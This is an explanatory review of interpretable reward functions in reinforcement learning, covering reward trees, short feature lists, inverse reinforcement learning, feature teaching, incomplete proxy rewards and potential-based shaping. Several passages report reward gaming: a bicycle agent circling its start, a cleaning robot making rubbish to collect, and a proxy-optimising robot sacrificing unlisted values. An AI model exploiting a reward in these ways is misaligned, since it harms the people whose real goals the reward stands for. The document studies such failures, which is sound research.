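# Interpretable reward functions: trees, small feature sets and the cost to learning speed

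## What does it mean to restrict the form of a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. A designer can write this rule by hand, or a neural network can learn it from human judgements. If a network learns it, nobody can tell what the agent has an incentive to do just by reading the rule.

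An interpretable reward function has a form that people can read, such as a short weighted list of named features or a small decision tree. Researchers have built such rewards for grid worlds, simulated vehicles and aircraft. But a reward restricted to a simple form can leave out part of what people want, or give the agent so little guidance that it learns slowly.

### The basic terms

At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. The environment then gives it the reward R(s,a) and moves it to a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most researchers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

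Suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor of three cells. Moving right from cell 3 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of 0. Let γ be 0.9 and the policy be "always go right". The value of a state is the expected return from following the policy from there, so cell 3 has value 10, cell 2 has value 9 and cell 1 has value 8.1.

Suppose the agent in cell 2 steps left once and then returns to its policy. It receives a reward of 0 and lands in cell 1, whose value of 8.1 is discounted by one step to 7.29. The advantage of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual choice. Stepping left has an advantage of 0 + 7.29 − 9 = −1.71, and stepping right has an advantage of 0 because the policy would have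 done that anyway. Both moves give an immediate reward of 0, even though stepping left is a mistake.

### Designed rewards and learned rewards

In reward design, an expert who already knows the task writes the reward function. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) describes a teacher who starts with an original reward and a policy that is optimal under it, then replaces that reward with a new one. The teacher wants the new reward to be readable and informative, meaning that it speeds up learning. It should also satisfy policy invariance, which means that any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original. Devidze illustrates the danger of a reward without this property with a cleaning robot that earns reward for collecting rubbish and therefore makes more rubbish to collect.

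In reward learning, an algorithm infers the reward function from what people do or say. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual kinds of evidence: demonstrations, numerical scores, approval, corrections and rankings. The paper uses preference labels, which a person gives by watching two recorded behaviours and picking the better one. People find such comparisons easier than absolute scores, and their answers vary less, partly because they don't have to keep a fixed scale in mind.

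To turn labels into a reward function, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If G(A) and G(B) are the returns of two recordings under some candidate reward function, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)) / β)).

The positive number β sets how noisy the person's choices are. Suppose the candidate reward for a robot that has to reach a charging dock gives recording A a return of 3 and recording B a return of 1. With β = 1, the model predicts that the person picks A with probability 0.88. With β = 4, which describes a much less consistent person, the probability falls to 0.62. Adding 100 to both returns doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between the returns.

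Training then searches for the reward function that makes the collected labels most probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which is 0.13 if the person picked A and 2.13 if the person picked B. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same model as the standard way to train reward models for language models, with one score for a whole answer instead of a sum over steps. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use Thurstone's model, a close relative that replaces the logistic curve with a normal distribution and lets them track uncertainty. They remark that the two models often behave alike in practice.

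An expert who knows the optimal policy can verify mathematically that a designed reward preserves it. For a learned reward, there is usually no known optimal policy to check against, so many experiments replace the human labeller with an oracle, a program that generates preference labels from a true reward known to the experimenter.

### One formula for tables, feature lists and trees

Much of the work on readable rewards, designed or learned, uses a weighted sum:

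R(s,a) = φ · f(s,a) = φ₁f₁(s,a) + φ₂f₂(s,a) + … + φ_d f_d(s,a).

The feature map f turns a state and an action into d quantities, and φ holds one weight for each. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, use this form with features that are either 0 or 1. (Bewley and Lecue write the same equation with φ for the feature map and r for the weights.)

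The formula restricts the reward function only when someone limits the features or the weights. Without such limits, every state-action pair can have its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, and the weights then form a complete table of rewards. Such a table can represent any reward function on a finite set of states and actions. For the corridor, it has six weights, five equal to 0 and one equal to 10.

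One way to restrict the form of a reward function is to use a short list of features. For the docking robot, f might hold the metres gained towards the dock in this step and a 1 if the robot hits a wall. With weights 1 and −5, a step that gains half a metre and ends in a collision earns 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. A person can read the whole objective from the two features and their weights, and can see what it omits, such as battery use.

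In a reward tree, yes/no tests sort each state-action pair into a leaf, and each leaf holds one reward value. The feature map has one entry per leaf, which is 1 for the leaf the pair reaches and 0 for every other leaf, so the weighted sum equals that leaf's weight, which is its reward value. A tree for the docking robot could first test whether the robot is within a metre of the dock, and give a reward of 1 if it is. Otherwise, a second test checks whether the robot faces the dock, and the reward is 0 if it does and −0.5 if it does not.

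Bewley and Lecue point out that, as a consequence, the return of a recording without discounting can be found by counting the steps spent in each leaf, multiplying each count by the leaf's value and adding the results. Suppose recording A spends four steps near the dock, four far away but facing it, and two facing away. Its return is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. If recording B spends two, six and two steps in the same leaves, its return is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. These are the returns from the preference example above, and the tree shows that they differ because A spends two more steps near the dock.

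Bewley and colleagues place trees between linear rewards on fixed features, which can express very little, and deep neural networks, which are hard to interpret. For example, a single weight on speed can only make going faster always better or always worse, while a tree with two thresholds can reward a middle range of speeds. This flexibility comes from letting the learning algorithm choose the tree's tests, and so build the feature map itself. Devidze and colleagues instead fix the tree by hand and optimise only the weights.

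### Three restrictions in the literature

A structural constraint is a limit on the form that a reward function may take. Researchers have mainly used three.

The first restriction caps the number of states that carry any reward. Devidze's thesis calls this sparseness and measures it by counting the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. One test case, ROOM, is a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, where the agent has four actions. The original reward is non-zero for only one of the 196 state-action pairs. The designer can then add rewards in a small number of other cells, for instance five, and must choose which ones.

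Others limit the number of features. In a version of ROOM, Devidze and colleagues divide the grid into ten regions, one of which contains only the goal cell, and give all cells in a region the same reward for the same action. With four actions, the reward function has 40 weights, one for each combination of region and action, however many cells the grid has. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, where the features are concepts that people can understand.

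The remaining restriction is that the reward function must be a tree, usually with a cap on the number of leaves. In LINEK, a one-dimensional task where the agent must fetch a key before going to the goal, Devidze and colleagues sort states into five groups by the agent's location and whether it has the key. Five groups and three actions give 15 leaves. Bewley and colleagues learned trees of about 20 leaves for simulated aircraft manoeuvres and judged them small enough to understand as a whole.

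### Sparse rewards and compact rewards

Sparseness is only one way to make a reward function readable. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) note that a sparse reward is easy to understand because the reader need only look at the few places where it is non-zero. They add that a reward which is non-zero everywhere can be just as easy to understand if, for example, it takes only two values depending on the region. Such a reward is compact, meaning that a few numbers or rules describe it. The 49-cell grid shows how much sparseness and compactness can differ.

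| Reward on the 49-cell grid | Cells with non-zero reward | Reward values to read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for one action in the goal cell | 1 | 1 |
| Goal cell and five other cells, a separate value for each action | up to 6 | up to 24 |
| 0.1 in the right half, −0.1 in the left half | 49 | 2 |

The last reward is as dense as a reward can be, but a tree with a single test can represent it. To understand the middle one, which is sparse, a reader still has to take in six locations and up to 24 values. Devidze explicitly uses sparseness as a proxy for ease of interpretation, but for most readers that proxy would rank these two rewards in the wrong order. The difference between sparse and compact rewards also matters for learning speed, because evidence that agents learn slowly from sparse rewards isn't necessarily evidence against compact ones.

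### Why people want a readable reward

The most direct benefit is that someone can inspect the objective before training. Jenner and Gleave call the alternative, training a policy and watching it, expensive and brittle, because if the policy performs badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training. Watching the policy may also miss an error. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a driving agent that learns to value braking when the dashboard brake light is on, because the two always occurred together in its data. A readable reward would list the light among its features. During training, a reward tree lets an engineer trace each unit of reward to the leaf that assigned it, to see which rule the agent is pursuing at that moment. Engineers can also easily compare two readable objectives rule by rule, for example before and after adding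 a new batch of labels. A numerical distance between two black-box reward models shows that they differ, but not which one is right.

### Readable rewards, readable policies and explanations after the fact

Most work on explaining reinforcement learning concerns policies. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque one. Decision trees are common in both groups, so a reward tree is easy to confuse with a policy tree. The leaves of a policy tree hold actions, such as "turn left", while those of a reward tree hold reward values used to train an agent, which can still be an opaque neural network.

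Michaud and colleagues argue that an agent's reward function may be easier to understand than its policy. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Michaud and colleagues expect the difference in difficulty to grow as agents become more capable, because the agents' behaviour will become more complicated faster than their goals. The reward function shows what an agent has an incentive to do, but they acknowledge that the agent may optimise it imperfectly, which only a study of the policy will reveal.

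Post hoc explanation describes a black-box reward model after training, without changing it. Michaud and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where the agent should earn 1 for reaching a goal block. They trained a network to reproduce the true reward and measured which pixels affected its output. The pattern suggested that the network had learned a different rule, "1 if no goal block is visible, otherwise 0", which works because the agent covers the block when it arrives. They confirmed this with hand-made test images. When the block was deleted, the network still output nearly 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. Policies trained on the faulty reward nevertheless earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct one. Michaud and colleagues found this silent misalignment only because they formed a hypothesis and built images to test it.

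Jenner and Gleave used a different post hoc method, searching for the simplest reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. When they deliberately obscured hand-written grid-world rewards, the method recovered something close to the originals. Rewards learned from preference labels were still noisy and hard to read after simplification.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories (2024)* accepts that decision trees make a reward function more readable by construction, but warns that restricting its form in this way can harm performance, and therefore explains unrestricted models after training. Michaud and colleagues, however, worry that a decision tree fitted to a finished reward model may leave out the part that contains the failure. Training the agent on the reward tree itself avoids this problem, because the rules that a person reads are the ones that determine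 the agent's reward.

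## Where do the features come from, and what happens when one is missing?

A short weighted list or a small tree can reward only what its features measure, so it matters who chose the features and how. The earliest methods used a hand-written list of features and learned only the weights.

### Matching an expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving, where drivers trade off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive but could not confidently write down the weights for these factors. Their algorithm instead learns from an expert's demonstrations, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

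The method relies on a property of weighted sums. For each feature, add up its discounted values over a run and take the average over many runs. The resulting list of totals is the policy's feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + …].

Since the reward is φ · f, a policy π has expected return φ · μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return under any weights φ, including the expert's unknown weights.

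Suppose the features are "in the right lane" and "collision". The expert's totals are 60 and 0.2, and the learner's are 59.6 and 0.5. The totals differ by 0.4 and 0.3, so the distance between the two lists is 0.5. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, which means the returns can differ by at most 0.5. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, the expert's return is 29.9 and the learner's is 29.55.

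Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then trains a new policy that is optimal under those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above a chosen tolerance. The designer can then pick a policy by inspection, or let the algorithm mix the policies so that their combined feature expectations come within the tolerance of the expert's. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features, which is one practical reason to keep the feature list short. In a grid world with 64 regions and one feature per region, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions carried reward.

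The guarantee covers performance but not the weights. Many different weights can make the same policy optimal, and the algorithm may never find the expert's. For a simulated car with 15 features, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the learned weights mostly made sense. Considerate driving produced a weight of −0.077 on collisions and 0.032 on the right lane. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, yet collisions received a weight of +0.009. Taken literally, this means the driver slightly preferred to collide with other cars, though the weight is tiny next to the 0.81 for the middle lane.

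The guarantee also assumes that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward exactly. Abbeel and Ng show that if none does, the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest remaining error in any state. With γ = 0.99, an error of at most 0.01 per step can total up to 1 over a run. Because the error can favour the expert and count against the learner, it can create a gap of up to 2 points between their returns, where the maximum return is 100.

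This loss is mild, but a missing feature can cause a much larger error. If the list covered lanes but not the distance to the nearest car, the reward would be off by the full crash penalty in any collision. A learner could then match the expert's time in each lane exactly and still hit cars that the expert steered around.

### Building features from simpler ones

One response is to give the algorithm every measurement the designer can think of and let it determine which ones matter. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) showed that this can work very badly when the reward is a plain weighted sum of the measurements, and proposed an alternative called FIRL.

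FIRL receives demonstrations and a large collection of simple component features. It first looks for rewards that explain the demonstrations while staying close to what its current features can express. It then fits a decision tree to those rewards. Each leaf corresponds to a conjunction of tests, such as "a police car is nearby and the speed is above 2", and these conjunctions become the features for the next round. Levine and colleagues describe the algorithm as returning both a reward function and the features it depends on. It is therefore closely related to the method Bewley and colleagues later used to learn reward trees from preference labels.

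Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts. The lawful expert did not speed in the right lane, and the outlaw sped except near police cars. Many of the component features were irrelevant to either style. The comparison included maximum margin planning (MMP), which fits a linear reward, and a boosted version that adds features by training classifiers. The table shows the results for the lawful style.

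| Method | Expert's actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosted MMP, started from a relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Abbeel and Ng's method, which cannot discard features, did little better than chance. Levine and colleagues also blame irrelevant features for the standard boosted method's poor results. The boosted version in the table matched the expert's average speed exactly, but in videos it sometimes sped in the right lane, which the law-abiding expert never did. The researchers used their own environment, and even FIRL mispredicted more than a fifth of the expert's actions. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to assume that a longer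 list of features can safely replace a well-chosen one.

Later methods select features in other ways. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a flexible nonlinear function and estimated how relevant each feature was to the expert's policy. Their method can represent more complicated objectives, but it doesn't produce a simple list of weights. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) learns readable rewards and selects the relevant state features automatically.

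All of these methods still need someone to decide what the system measures. FIRL can combine "police car nearby" with "speed above 2", but if no component detects police cars, no combination of the existing components is likely to do so.

### Teaching a robot a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people add a feature after the robot has started work. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The robot's features might include the angle of the cup and its height above the table, but not its distance from the laptop. Most learning methods would respond to the push by adjusting the weights on the existing features, and so would learn the wrong thing from it.

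The robot first estimates how well its current features explain the person's corrective push. If the push looks close to random under any plausible weighting, the robot infers that a feature is missing and asks the person for feature traces. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. The feature should decrease all the way along, so every pair of positions on the trace provides a comparison. The traces averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, applied here to single states instead of whole recordings. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the original push to estimate the weight.

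Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. The comparison method trained a neural network on full demonstrations, using the same two starting features and more data points. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested.

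They also had 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, teach three features to a simulated arm, using ten traces for each. The participants' features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts, although a sample of 12 could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on the participants' features also beat the demonstration method, even though experts had given the demonstrations on the physical robot. However, experts also supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the participants did only part of the teaching.

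*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* starts with an incomplete list of features and extends it when those features can't explain a person's correction. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a setting in which the person teaches every feature separately before demonstrating the whole task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes feature traces as purely supplementary feedback, because the robot still needs other evidence to learn how much each feature matters.

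The new entry is harder to read because it is itself a neural network. An engineer can read its label, "distance from the laptop", and plot its output, but cannot read the rule that produces the output. This has mattered in practice, because when Bobu and colleagues gave the network both positions and orientations as input, it picked up spurious correlations between them. They therefore trained each feature on only one of the two, which meant a person still had to know which kind of input was relevant.

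### When the reward omits something people value

If nobody corrects the robot, it keeps optimising an incomplete list of features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the resulting harm can be unlimited. This is probably the most serious theoretical objection to small feature sets.

In their model, L attributes describe the world, and a person wants more of each. The attributes all draw on limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The robot then maximizes this proxy within the resource limits.

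Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster if life at the floor is tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is a disaster. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below it, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns,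 together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet the condition.

Suppose the owner of a delivery robot values speed x and care with parcels y. Both are measured against a baseline of 0, so they can be negative. The robot's time is limited, which gives the constraint x + y ≤ 0. The owner's utility is

U = (1 − 2^(−x)) + (1 − 2^(−y)).

Each further unit of speed or care adds half as much value as the one before, and each further unit lost takes away twice as much. The reward function includes only speed, and the robot starts out slow and careful.

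| Speed x (the proxy reward) | Care y | Owner's utility U |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −30.03 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,022.00 |

At first the incomplete reward helps, because the robot was too slow. An owner who evaluated it only during this phase would conclude that the reward worked. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility collapses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of content recommendation with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, optimising it eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

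The result depends heavily on how far care can fall. If care cannot fall below −2, perhaps because the parcels are hard to damage, the robot stops at a utility of −2.25, which is no worse than where it began. The result also depends on a proxy that keeps rising, but a reward tree with a few leaves can give only a few different rewards. Suppose a tree gives a reward of 1 if speed is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The robot gains nothing by going faster than 0, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the tree still doesn't protect the parcels, because the robot earns the same reward at a speed of 0 whether care is 0 or −5.

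The theorem also applies to rewards that aren't readable, such as a neural network that never learned to value care. But a strict cap on the number of features guarantees an omission whenever people value more attributes than the features can cover. A single feature can cover several attributes, as a customer rating might reflect both speed and care, but then the reader has to find out what goes into the rating.

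A feature list can also contain one feature too many. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward an instrumental goal, which is worth reaching only because it leads to something else. In its main example, the terminal goal gives a large proxy reward M, but going for it commits the agent to a very long stay in a common state, so the average reward per step is low. The agent can get a higher average, M/20 per step, by staying at the instrumental goal, so it never moves on. In the LINEK task, a positive weight on holding the key could have a similar effect. Someone reading the list might well approve that weight, because the agent has to pick up the key to solve the task.

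### Revising the list, and noticing what it lacks

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for omissions. The first is a robot that leaves every unlisted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the reward is then an equal gain for the person. They acknowledge that such a robot would be hard to build, because it would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things.

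The second is to revise the reward as the world changes. This fails if the robot can be arbitrarily wasteful, since it might destroy a great deal of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone can react. In that case the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices unlisted attributes only as far as doing so improves the listed ones. They prove that the person can then become better off, at least for small changes, by listing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource.

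In the delivery example, a little more speed is initially worth 16 times as much as a little more care, so the owner lists only speed. The ratio falls to 1 when both attributes reach 0, and the owner stops the robot there. Utility has risen from −2.25 to 0, the best possible value, with a list that never held more than one feature. For this to work, the owner must know that care matters, see that it is declining, and check often enough that the robot cannot overshoot by much. The robot must also let the owner stop it.

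Defenders of readable rewards can argue that a written list makes a missing feature easier to notice. For example, Abbeel and Ng mention in their introduction that drivers prefer not to change lanes too often, but the 15 features in their simulator record only the current lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. A reader who compares the two passages can see that lane changes are missing, which no one could discover by looking through the weights of a neural network.

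In this case, though, the reader has a second list to compare with the first. Without one, the reader has to think of the missing feature unprompted, and designers who forgot it once may forget it again. It is plausible that readers notice omissions, but the experiments described here do not show it, because none asked people to read a feature list and say what it lacked. Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to teach. They acknowledge that they did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as they would when correcting a robot, and that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to teach even if people know they are missing.

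There is better support for using corrections to detect missing features, and short feature lists help here too. A robot with three features can detect that no weighting of them explains a person's push. A large neural network could fit almost any push, so a poor fit would rarely reveal a missing feature. But this method only works after a person has seen the robot do something wrong and stepped in. In the delivery example, the owner would have no reason to step in until the robot had already become too fast.

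## Why does a reward that is easy to read tend to teach slowly?

A reward function can include everything people value and still give an agent little to learn from. For many tasks, the easiest reward function to read gives a single reward, when the agent reaches the goal. An agent trained on it gets no reward until it happens to succeed, and then has to learn which of its earlier actions helped.

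For example, suppose an agent starts in state 1 of a five-state corridor and can step left or right. Stepping right out of state 5 earns 10 and ends the episode. A wall blocks the left end, so stepping left in state 1 leaves the agent in place. All other moves earn 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that moves at random needs 30 steps on average to find the reward, and it learns little from its first success. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return that follows. After each step, it moves that Q-value towards the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the highest Q-value in the next state. If all Q-values start at 0, the first success changes only the Q-value for stepping right in state 5. On the next trip, the Q-value for stepping right in state 4 rises too, because state 5 now has a positive Q-value.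 If the agent walks straight to the exit each time, it needs five trips before its Q-values favour stepping right in state 1.

Learning can be far slower on longer tasks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) describes environments in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With A actions and T steps, there are A^T sequences, and any learning algorithm may have to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one. For two actions and 20 steps, that means more than 500,000 episodes.

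### Looking h steps ahead

To measure this delay, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), use the h-step optimality gap. Let π be an optimal policy, and let Q_h(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from step 0 to step h if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The gap is

δ_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,π(s)) − Q_h(s,a).

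A positive gap means the correct action already looks better than action a when the agent counts only the rewards up to step h. At h = 0, the agent counts only the immediate reward.

In state 1 of the corridor, the gap for stepping left is 0 from h = 0 to h = 3, because the agent cannot reach the reward in four moves. At h = 4 the gap jumps to 6.56, because an agent that went right has now received its reward and one that began by stepping left has not. From h = 5 the gap settles at 0.66, the true loss from wasting a step.

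If every wrong action had a positive gap at h = 0, the agent could try each action once in each state and keep the one with the highest reward. This would take ten trials in the corridor. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) had already used a related idea, the reward horizon, to explain why extra rewards help. In Laud's thesis, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), agents learned faster when the reward horizon was shorter, both in a grid world with random outcomes and in a two-legged walking task.

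But a long delay does not always make learning hard. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the single-sequence environment with one in which each correct action earns 1. They then change the second environment to give all of these rewards at the last step. The h-step gap is now 0 until the end, yet by their measure the task is as easy as before, because an agent can judge its first action by playing randomly afterwards and averaging the returns. With two actions and 20 steps, a correct first action raises this average by at least 1, whether the rewards come early or late. In the single-sequence environment it raises the average by only 1/524,288, which the agent has almost no chance of noticing.

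Laidlaw and colleagues tested this idea on 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks. In 104 of them, the actions that looked best under random play were also optimal. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved 80 of those 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that the property still holds approximately in more than half of these environments when some randomness is added. A positive gap at h = 0 is therefore enough to make learning easy, but many tasks can be learned without it.

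### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Rewarding progress along the way can reduce the delay, but it can also change which policy is optimal. Suppose we add a reward of 2 to the corridor for stepping right out of state 3. From state 4, going on to the exit is worth 9, while stepping back to state 3 and forward again forever is worth 1.8/(1 − 0.81) = 9.47, so the best policy now never leaves the corridor.

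Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. Their agent earned a reward whenever it rode towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode away, so it ended up circling its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Devidze and colleagues saw a milder version in the four-room grid, where the agent settled on suboptimal behaviour when they gave +1 for correct actions and −1 for other actions in five hand-picked cells.

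The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping. Moving to a state with a sufficiently higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent what it gained. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions are

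[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every run from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

Klassen's slides derive the same result using Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from the original task's optimal Q-values gives values that satisfy the defining equation for optimal Q-values in the shaped task. The Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. The same shift applies to the Q-values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

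The proof depends on how episodes end. Experimenters often cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, and the last potential then stays in the total unless they set it to 0. Suppose they end the corridor episode after two moves and use the optimal values as potentials. An agent that has walked to state 3 gets a shaping total of 0, and one that has stayed in state 1 gets −1.25, so the total now depends on the agent's behaviour. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also warn that finite horizons introduce bias.

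### The best potential, and what it does to the reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies for any potential Φ, but not every choice of Φ speeds up learning. The optimal state value, V*(s), is an especially good potential. The shaped reward is then R(s,a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the action's advantage under an optimal policy. It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for a suboptimal one.

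Devidze and colleagues prove that this makes the gap the same at every h. In the corridor, for example, an agent that makes a wrong move then follows the optimal policy, which earns a shaped reward of 0 at every step, so counting more steps doesn't change the initial penalty.

| State | Optimal value | Original reward, right | Original reward, left | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
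| 1 | 6.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1.90 |

For example, stepping left in state 3 earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54. If an agent starting from state 1 makes this mistake once, it leaves two steps late. Its original return falls from 6.56 to 5.31, and its shaped return falls by the same amount, from 0 to −1.25.

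A person who reads the original reward sees one number and knows that the agent should leave on the right. The shaped reward has five different penalties and no longer rewards leaving, because stepping out of state 5 now earns 0. In the 49-cell grid, the reader would have to read a table of 196 entries. Devidze classes a simple goal reward as readable but uninformative, and potential-based shaping as informative but hard to read.

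The designer also has to know the optimal values in advance, which amounts to having solved the task. Even then, learning can be slow. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With a start at 1, every action turns out worse than its starting value, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. With a start at −1, a slightly wrong action may turn out better than its starting value, and the agent may keep repeating it. A starting value just below 0 worked best because only the correct actions then turn out better than that value.

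Wiewiora (*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, 2003) proves that adding the potentials to the initial Q-values has the same effect on Q-learning as adding the shaping rewards. The designer of the corridor could therefore leave the reward at "10 for leaving" and put all the guidance into the agent's initial Q-values. This works when the agent stores its Q-values in a table. Müller and Kudenko note that initial values are harder to set in a neural network, which is one reason to consider training on a shaped copy of a readable reward instead.

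### Dense rewards that stay short

Sparse and informative rewards unavoidably conflict, because immediate rewards cannot favour the correct action in a state where every action earns 0. For the correct action to look best immediately in every state, each state where the agent can make a mistake must have a non-zero reward, which in the corridor means all five. A designer who allows non-zero rewards in only a few states must accept a longer delay before the correct action looks best in the others, and can at best choose those few states well, as the optimisation method of Devidze and colleagues does.

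A compact reward avoids this limit because it can be non-zero everywhere. For example, the reward "10 for leaving, −1 for stepping left" has two weights, and stepping right immediately earns at least 1 more than stepping left in all five states. This reward also preserves the optimal policy, because the penalty can only lower a policy's return and never applies to an agent that always steps right.

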